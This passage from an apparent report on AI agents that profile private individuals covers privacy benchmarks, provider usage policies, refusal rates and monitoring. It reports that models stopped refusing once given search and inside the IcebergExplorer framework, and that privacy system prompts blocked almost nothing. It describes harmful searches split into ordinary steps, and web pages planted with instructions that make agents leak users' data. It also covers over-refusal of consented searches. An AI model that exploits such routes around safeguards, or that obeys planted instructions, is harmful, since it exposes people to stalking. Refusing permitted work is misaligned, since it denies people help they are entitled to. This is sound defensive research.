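| None | 35.0% | 86.0% | 18.6% | 77.0% |
| Privacy instructions | 31.1% | 87.0% | 12.6% | 77.0% |
| Outgoing text checked and rewritten | 16.6% | 82.9% | 8.6% | 79.6% |

Yang and colleagues used one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and slightly reduced versions of both tests. Checking roughly halved the leaks with little loss of usefulness, so it is a good addition to any agent that sends messages. Leaks still occurred in about one in six PrivacyLens cases.

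Repeated use raises the risk of a leak. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 32.5% of tasks on a single run, and in 46.0% at least once over repeated runs. A single leak is enough to cause harm, because the recipient can't unlearn the information.

PrivacyLens and AgentDAM miss most of the risk to Dana. The private facts in these tests come from the user's own messages and files, not from public pages about a stranger, and neither test examines what the agent keeps afterwards. An agent could read the forum post, deduce Dana's diagnosis and store it for ten years without lowering its score, as long as it left the diagnosis out of what it sent. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the field, lists queries, tool calls, reasoning traces, messages between agents and memory among the things a complete evaluation would examine. Few existing evaluations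 cover more than two or three of the dimensions on its list.

### What people-search systems document

Papers on people-search systems describe how the systems find people in much more detail than how they store the results. TalentScout returns each candidate's name, organisation, role, links to evidence and a confidence score, which is close to a sensible list of fields. It saves each person twice, first as a quick draft and then as a checked entry, and merges the two using a candidate number. The paper, by He and colleagues, gives no retention period for these records and does not mention hashing. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which compares people-search platforms, publishes only overall scores and encourages adopters to have responsible data-handling policies.

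*APeB* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, shows that a detailed data minimisation plan is possible. Its plan replaces identifiers with substitutes, makes times less exact, limits how many past actions are kept for each user, and checks for stray phone numbers and addresses before release. A company that profiles job applicants could publish an equivalent plan without revealing how its search works.

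### Two objections

Deleting stored public facts reduces privacy risks, even though an agent can fetch them again for a few dollars. A thief who breaks into the organiser's database can't take a deleted record, and an employee can't reuse it to screen job applicants. Deletion also helps when the source has changed. If Dana removes her forum post, a new search may not find it, but an old copy would preserve it indefinitely. Deletion doesn't stop a determined searcher, so the organiser's expiry date won't prevent Dana's former partner from compiling a new profile.

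A harder objection to answer is that accurate linkage needs the fields that minimisation removes, such as the dates of birth that would tell the two Dana Whitlocks apart. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that writes dossiers on scholars, starting with the pages that identify each one. If it picks the wrong person's page, the error spreads to every publication and grant that follows.

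Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate", so an agent can use identifying details, but it doesn't have to keep them. To check that a speaker listed in an old programme is the physiotherapist at a clinic, it can compare the licence number on two pages, save the result and the date, and discard the number. It then can't check the number against pages it finds later unless it has kept a keyed hash of it.

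A conference organiser can check with Dana by writing "We believe you spoke about knee injuries" in the invitation. She can confirm or correct this in one line, so the agent doesn't need her date of birth.

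## Refusals, monitoring and protection at the source

Someone who wants to harm Dana Whitlock has no reason to follow a conference organiser's field list or delete her record after three months. Stopping that person requires a safeguard that acts on the search. The company running the model can refuse the request or close the account, and the websites that mention Dana can make their pages harder to collect. Dana can also ask publishers to remove pages about her.

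### What providers forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all forbid some profiling of private people, but on different grounds. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, dated 12 November 2026 according to the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, mostly restricts profiling based on the searcher's purpose. It bans unmasking pseudonymous people and compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". It also bans building profiles to sell or share without the person's consent, but only if the profiles serve another forbidden use. The patient with the bad knee breaks neither rule. A separate ban on collecting private information, such as health data, without permission might cover Dana's diagnosis, regardless of the patient's purpose.

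The policy exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the reporter has one of the banned purposes. It also lets Anthropic agree to different terms with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. A lender that uses Claude to judge someone's creditworthiness must have a qualified person review the result and tell the applicant that AI was involved.

An older Anthropic help page, *Using agents according to our usage policy*, was stricter about agents. It prohibited profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. That rule would have covered the lists of transgender teachers that journalists got from Meta's Muse.

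OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, focus instead on consent, forbidding users to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. Google's policy of December 2024 bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allows exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Meta's terms for its AI services forbid privacy violations and surveillance, and its licence for the downloadable Llama models forbids collecting or inferring sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so.

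A rule based on consent is clearer than one based on purpose, but read strictly, it would stop a woman from checking on a man before a first date. A rule based on purpose allows her search, but the company has to work out why she is searching. Both kinds of rule are most effective against businesses, because a recruitment agency that runs on one provider's model could lose its product by breaking the terms, while a stalker could lose only a free account.

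### Harmful searches made of ordinary steps

The request "Find out where Dana Whitlock lives" could come from an old friend who wants to send her a wedding invitation or from a man she has left, and the model would receive the same words from either.

Many searches don't include such an explicit request. Lermen and colleagues point out that their system for unmasking accounts gives the model only ordinary tasks, such as summarising a profile or ranking a list of candidates. Recruiting software does the same tasks routinely. A model that refused to rank people by how well they fit a description couldn't help someone find a conference speaker, and a model given only the ranking step has no information about the next step.

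Models have also been inconsistent in refusing when the request was plain. Chen and colleagues recorded how often three models declined to profile the same 30 researchers in different settings. In the table, "deep research" means a product that runs a long search and writes a report.

| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 Coder | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model without search | 70% | 97% | 10% |
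| Search and reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep research | 100% | 0% | Not tested |
| Inside IcebergExplorer | 3% | 17% | 30% |

Gemini and Qwen mostly refused when they couldn't search, even though they could have revealed hardly anything true. They never refused once they could look people up. Gemini's deep research product refused every time, which suggests that a company can block this kind of request in a product where it sees the whole task. The same model lost nearly all of this protection when it ran inside IcebergExplorer.

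These models date from 2025 or earlier, but Lermen and colleagues found in 2026 that agents refused in some scenarios but not in slightly different ones. Meta's newer Muse was also inconsistent.

Chen and colleagues then tried to strengthen the refusals with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. They instructed the model not to identify or profile private individuals, or infer traits such as their health or routines, and to refuse briefly, explain why and offer a safe alternative. They tested four models at four stages of IcebergExplorer's search: scoring search results, extracting facts, updating the profile and reasoning over everything found so far.

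In 15 of the 16 combinations, the instructions blocked nothing. The exception was GPT-4o at the reasoning stage, where they blocked 6.88% of attempts. That figure overstates the effect, since it includes answers that failed only because the model formatted them badly.

A low rate per step can still matter if one refusal ends the search. IcebergExplorer runs up to five rounds, so if refusals were independent, the chance of at least one would be

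$$1 - (1 - 0.0688)^5 \approx 30\%.$$

GPT-4o refused to profile the same share of researchers in the main test, so the added instructions may have made no difference.

Privacy instructions worked much better in Ko and colleagues' test of unrequested identification, where the model could finish an ordinary analysis without naming anyone. IcebergExplorer's software, by contrast, prompts for a profile at every step. Instructions therefore seem to help prevent accidental profiling much more than deliberate profiling. Training a model to refuse might work better than a prompt, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

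### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring covers everything an account does over time, so it can use evidence that a refusal can't. One search for Dana's address reveals very little about the searcher, but searching for it every month for two years is alarming, as is requesting profiles of 200 teachers in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues suggest filters to detect this kind of repeated profiling. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit the account, or close it.

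False alarms are a serious problem because harmful searches are presumably rare. Suppose a provider handles a million searches for people a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. If its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 900 harmful searches and 9,990 harmless ones. Closing every flagged account would punish about 11 innocent users for each guilty one. It would be better to have a person review the account first, or to ask the user what the search is for.

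Monitoring also creates a record of who looked up whom. A log showing that a woman searched for her former husband's address, and then for a shelter, is sensitive, so the retention limits that apply to profiles should apply to these logs too. But a provider that deletes its logs after a few days can't detect a pattern of searches made once a month.

None of this affects a searcher who runs a downloaded model. Lermen and colleagues note that anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model and that nobody monitors its use. Meta's licence for Llama still applies, but Meta never sees the search. The searcher may not give up much ability either, since some downloadable models did about as well as any in Wen and Li's re-identification tests.

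### Testing before release

爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a serious misuse and to test for it before releasing a model, as they do for hacking. A company could recruit volunteers, give the model the kind of questions the private investigators had to answer, and record its score and the cost.

A safety test would have to put the model inside a search loop. IcebergExplorer got far more out of GPT-4o than search and reasoning alone did, so a test of the simpler setup would have missed most of the risk. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request.

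An evaluation doesn't stop anyone from profiling people unless the company acts on the result. The company can hardly remove the ability, because an agent uses the same skills to profile Dana as to review the research on running injuries. It could delay the release of the search tool or strengthen its monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide how to respond before release, since it can't withdraw the copies afterwards.

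### The cost of refusing too often

All 30 researchers in the refusal table had agreed to the searches, so every refusal there blocked something the person had permitted. The models had no way to detect this consent. They can't verify press credentials either, so even if a policy exempts journalism, a reporter tracing the owner of a contractor favoured by a minister may get the same refusal as a stalker.

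Anthropic already lets some cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for looser safeguards. A similar scheme could serve newsrooms and domestic violence shelters. It would probably work less well for freelancers, and a shelter might not want to tell an AI company whom it is looking up.

Abuse survivors have the strongest case for getting an answer. A woman who has moved to escape a former partner needs to know whether her new address is online, but he might type exactly the same question to find her. The assistant could ask for the address and report only whether a public page links it to her. She already knows the address, but he would have to guess it. He could still check an address he suspected, so the assistant would have to limit the number of tries.

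People could use the same design to check whether their own phone number or date of birth is exposed, but it can't show them exposure they don't expect. Dana may not realise that her finishing time links her to the forum post. To find out, she needs a full profile of herself, and a provider would probably have to verify her identity before supplying one.

Most of the volunteers who read their own dossiers wanted neither a complete ban nor unrestricted help. 爱范儿 reports that in the final questionnaire, 42% said assistants should usually refuse to profile people and 14% said they should usually help. The other 44% presumably chose something in between or had no view. The volunteers had just read about themselves, so they were thinking as the person profiled, and they might have answered differently about a stranger applying to rent their spare room.

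### What publishers can change

Agents can't use a page that has been deleted, whichever model they run on. Publishers can often get much of the same protection without deleting the page.

Chen and colleagues propose that websites automatically strip hidden data, such as a photograph's location, on upload. Readers lose nothing by this, but it doesn't protect what the picture itself shows. Some platforms also run text recognition on images, so the words on a whiteboard in the background can become searchable.

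Hidden data can be hard to remove later. Git computes each commit's identifier partly from the time and time zone, so a code-hosting site can't delete the time zone from old work without changing the commit's identifier. Programmers can avoid the problem by recording new commits in universal time.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that publishers use initials where a full name isn't necessary and don't link a person's accounts without permission. If the race organiser had listed "D. W." with the finishing time, the agent would have had much more trouble getting from Dana's name to the forum post. But one reason for publishing the list is that runners like to look up their friends, and initials would make that harder. The organiser could instead show full names for a month and initials after that.

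Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how quickly anyone can collect user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. Copying 89,000 accounts, the size of their largest candidate pool, takes about a day at one account per second but almost two and a half years at 100 accounts a day. A limit of 100 a day hardly slows a search for one person, since IcebergExplorer's results were based on about 14 web addresses per researcher. It also doesn't apply to the platform's own agent, such as Meta's Muse.

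A website's operator can also ask search engines not to index a page. If the patients' forum did this, Dana's post would no longer appear in a search for a physiotherapist and a time of 4:07, but a newly diagnosed physiotherapist looking for advice wouldn't find it either. Hiding posts from non-members after six months would be a reasonable compromise, because anyone could still answer new questions. It wouldn't remove copies that web archives had already made, and a determined searcher could join the forum.

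### Eleven platforms with built-in AI

Many platforms now have AI assistants that draw on what their users publish. Chen and colleagues say they reviewed ten large platforms and applications, but their results list 11, including Google, Reddit, TikTok and WeChat. They gave each platform's AI ten usernames and asked for profiles. Eight of the AIs answered directly, Weibo's answered indirectly, and WeChat's and Reddit's declined.

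Every platform's privacy controls included some way to opt out, and eight platforms let users view or delete their history. But deleting a history mainly protects the person who used the assistant. If a stranger asks the assistant about Dana, the history belongs to the stranger, so Dana can't delete it. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the deletion options largely symbolic, because platforms kept conversations for security or auditing.

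When the researchers reported the problem, only the workplace app Feishu planned to act. Four other platforms replied, including Microsoft, which asked for details.

### Self-audits and requests to delete

Profiling can help the person profiled. After Chen and colleagues showed volunteers which pages had exposed them, some stopped posting on the riskiest platforms and removed the links between their accounts. The researchers also helped volunteers send publishers specific deletion requests, which removed original pages and copies of them, though the paper doesn't give a success rate. All the volunteers had said the sources were beyond their control, but some of them had been too pessimistic.

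A good audit finds the details that connect pages, which may be easier to remove than the pages themselves. Lermen and colleagues advise pseudonymous users to consider the combination of details they have shared, such as a city, a job and an unusual hobby. Dana could keep her forum post but cut her daughter's age and her own finishing time. If her country has 60,000 physiotherapists and one adult in 500 has multiple sclerosis, the remaining details would fit about 120 people. She would have to make these cuts before someone copied the post.

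Europeans can demand that an organisation erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if, for example, keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression, so the local newspaper could probably keep its photo caption. Dana could also ask Google to stop showing a page in searches for her name. This would protect her less from an agent than from a curious neighbour, because the page can still appear when the agent searches for her job and town.

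Some American laws protect the home addresses of specific groups. New Jersey's Daniel's Law, named after Judge Salas's murdered son, lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand the removal of their home addresses. Many states also give abuse survivors a substitute address for official records. This keeps the real address out of those records, which is more reliable than trying to remove copies later.

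### California's deletion platform

Data brokers are businesses that gather and sell information about people who didn't give it to them directly. For years, Californians have had the right to make brokers delete their data, but they had to contact each one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*, close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers received no deletion requests from Californians in their latest reporting period.

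On 1 January 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, launched the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one request to all registered brokers. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 sign-ups by 2 June and over 580 brokers. By 25 August more than 500,000 people, a little over 1% of the state's population, had registered, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026).

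Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* says brokers must collect new requests at least every 45 days. They then have 45 days to delete matching records, so a person may wait about three months. A broker that ignores valid requests faces a fine of $200 a day for each one. CalPrivacy planned to review how brokers handled the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. The number of sign-ups shows that people want deletion, but it doesn't measure how many records brokers have deleted.

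CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that DROP hashes the details people enter, and brokers compare the hashes with their own records. A request with Dana's current email address won't match a record that has only her old one. Adding an advertising ID or a vehicle identification number improves the chance of a match, but requires people to supply more data. And because every broker must be able to compute the same hashes, a dishonest one could hash guessed details and look for matches among the requests.

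After deleting a record, a broker must keep a suppression list so that it doesn't collect or sell the person's data again, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. Without this list, the broker could acquire the record again the next time it buys data. Brokers don't have to delete information that the government makes public.

If Dana lived in California, DROP wouldn't affect any of her five pages, because none belongs to a data broker. But it could remove her home address from a people-search site, which may matter more for her safety, since stalkers and agents can both buy such records.

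### False trails

Some defences leave the page up but try to confuse the agent that reads it, by adding either instructions to abandon its task or invented personal details. Yupei Liu and colleagues, who proposed these defences, found that they worked against models extracting details from personal web pages. Chen and colleagues tested them on IcebergExplorer, counting a success whenever the model produced unusable output or recorded a false detail. The success rate was zero for three of the four models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.23% for each method alone and zero for the two combined.

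This defence will probably get weaker. Criminals hide instructions on web pages to make agents leak their users' data, so AI companies train agents to ignore such instructions. That training also makes agents harder for Dana to confuse.

Paleka and colleagues tested decoys that looked like ordinary facts on one volunteer. 爱范儿 reports that they thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper, changed the birth year and home town on a social media profile, and altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent wrote in its dossier that the volunteer was engaging in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking her used 5% more of the agent's budget, which would be about $5 on a $100 dossier.

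The agent could presumably compare the decoys with true versions elsewhere. Decoys might work better for someone with only two or three pages about them, but one trial isn't enough to tell. Decoys also have drawbacks. A false birth year makes it harder to tell Dana from the other Dana Whitlock, and an employer who reads that an applicant has planted false information may well hold it against her.

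### Coverage compared

| Measure | Searcher with a downloaded model | Determined investigator | Pages published by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals and account monitoring | No effect | May cause delay | Covered while the provider's model does the search |
| Removing metadata | Works | Removes some clues | Only if the publisher does it |
| Limits on bulk access and indexing | Works mainly against mass searches | Causes delay | Only if the publisher does it |
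| Shorter visibility | Works | Fails if a copy survives | Only if the publisher does it |
| Individual deletion requests | Works | Fails if a copy survives | Needs the publisher's agreement or a legal right |
| DROP | Works | Leaves other sources | Registered brokers only |
| Planted text and decoys | Little effect in tests | Probably little effect | No change |

One large advantage of provider safeguards is that they can cover all five of Dana's pages without anyone contacting the clinic or the newspaper. Most casual searchers will use whatever assistant is on their phone, so a refusal from it could stop many people like the patient with the bad knee.

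The other measures mostly raise the cost of a search. If a profile of Dana cost $50 instead of $3, the patient would give up, but an employer about to hire her might still pay, and a former partner very probably would. If the former partner has a downloaded model, protection depends on whether the address or the playground appears on a page at all. Only the newspaper can remove "two minutes from our front door" from the caption under Iris's photograph.
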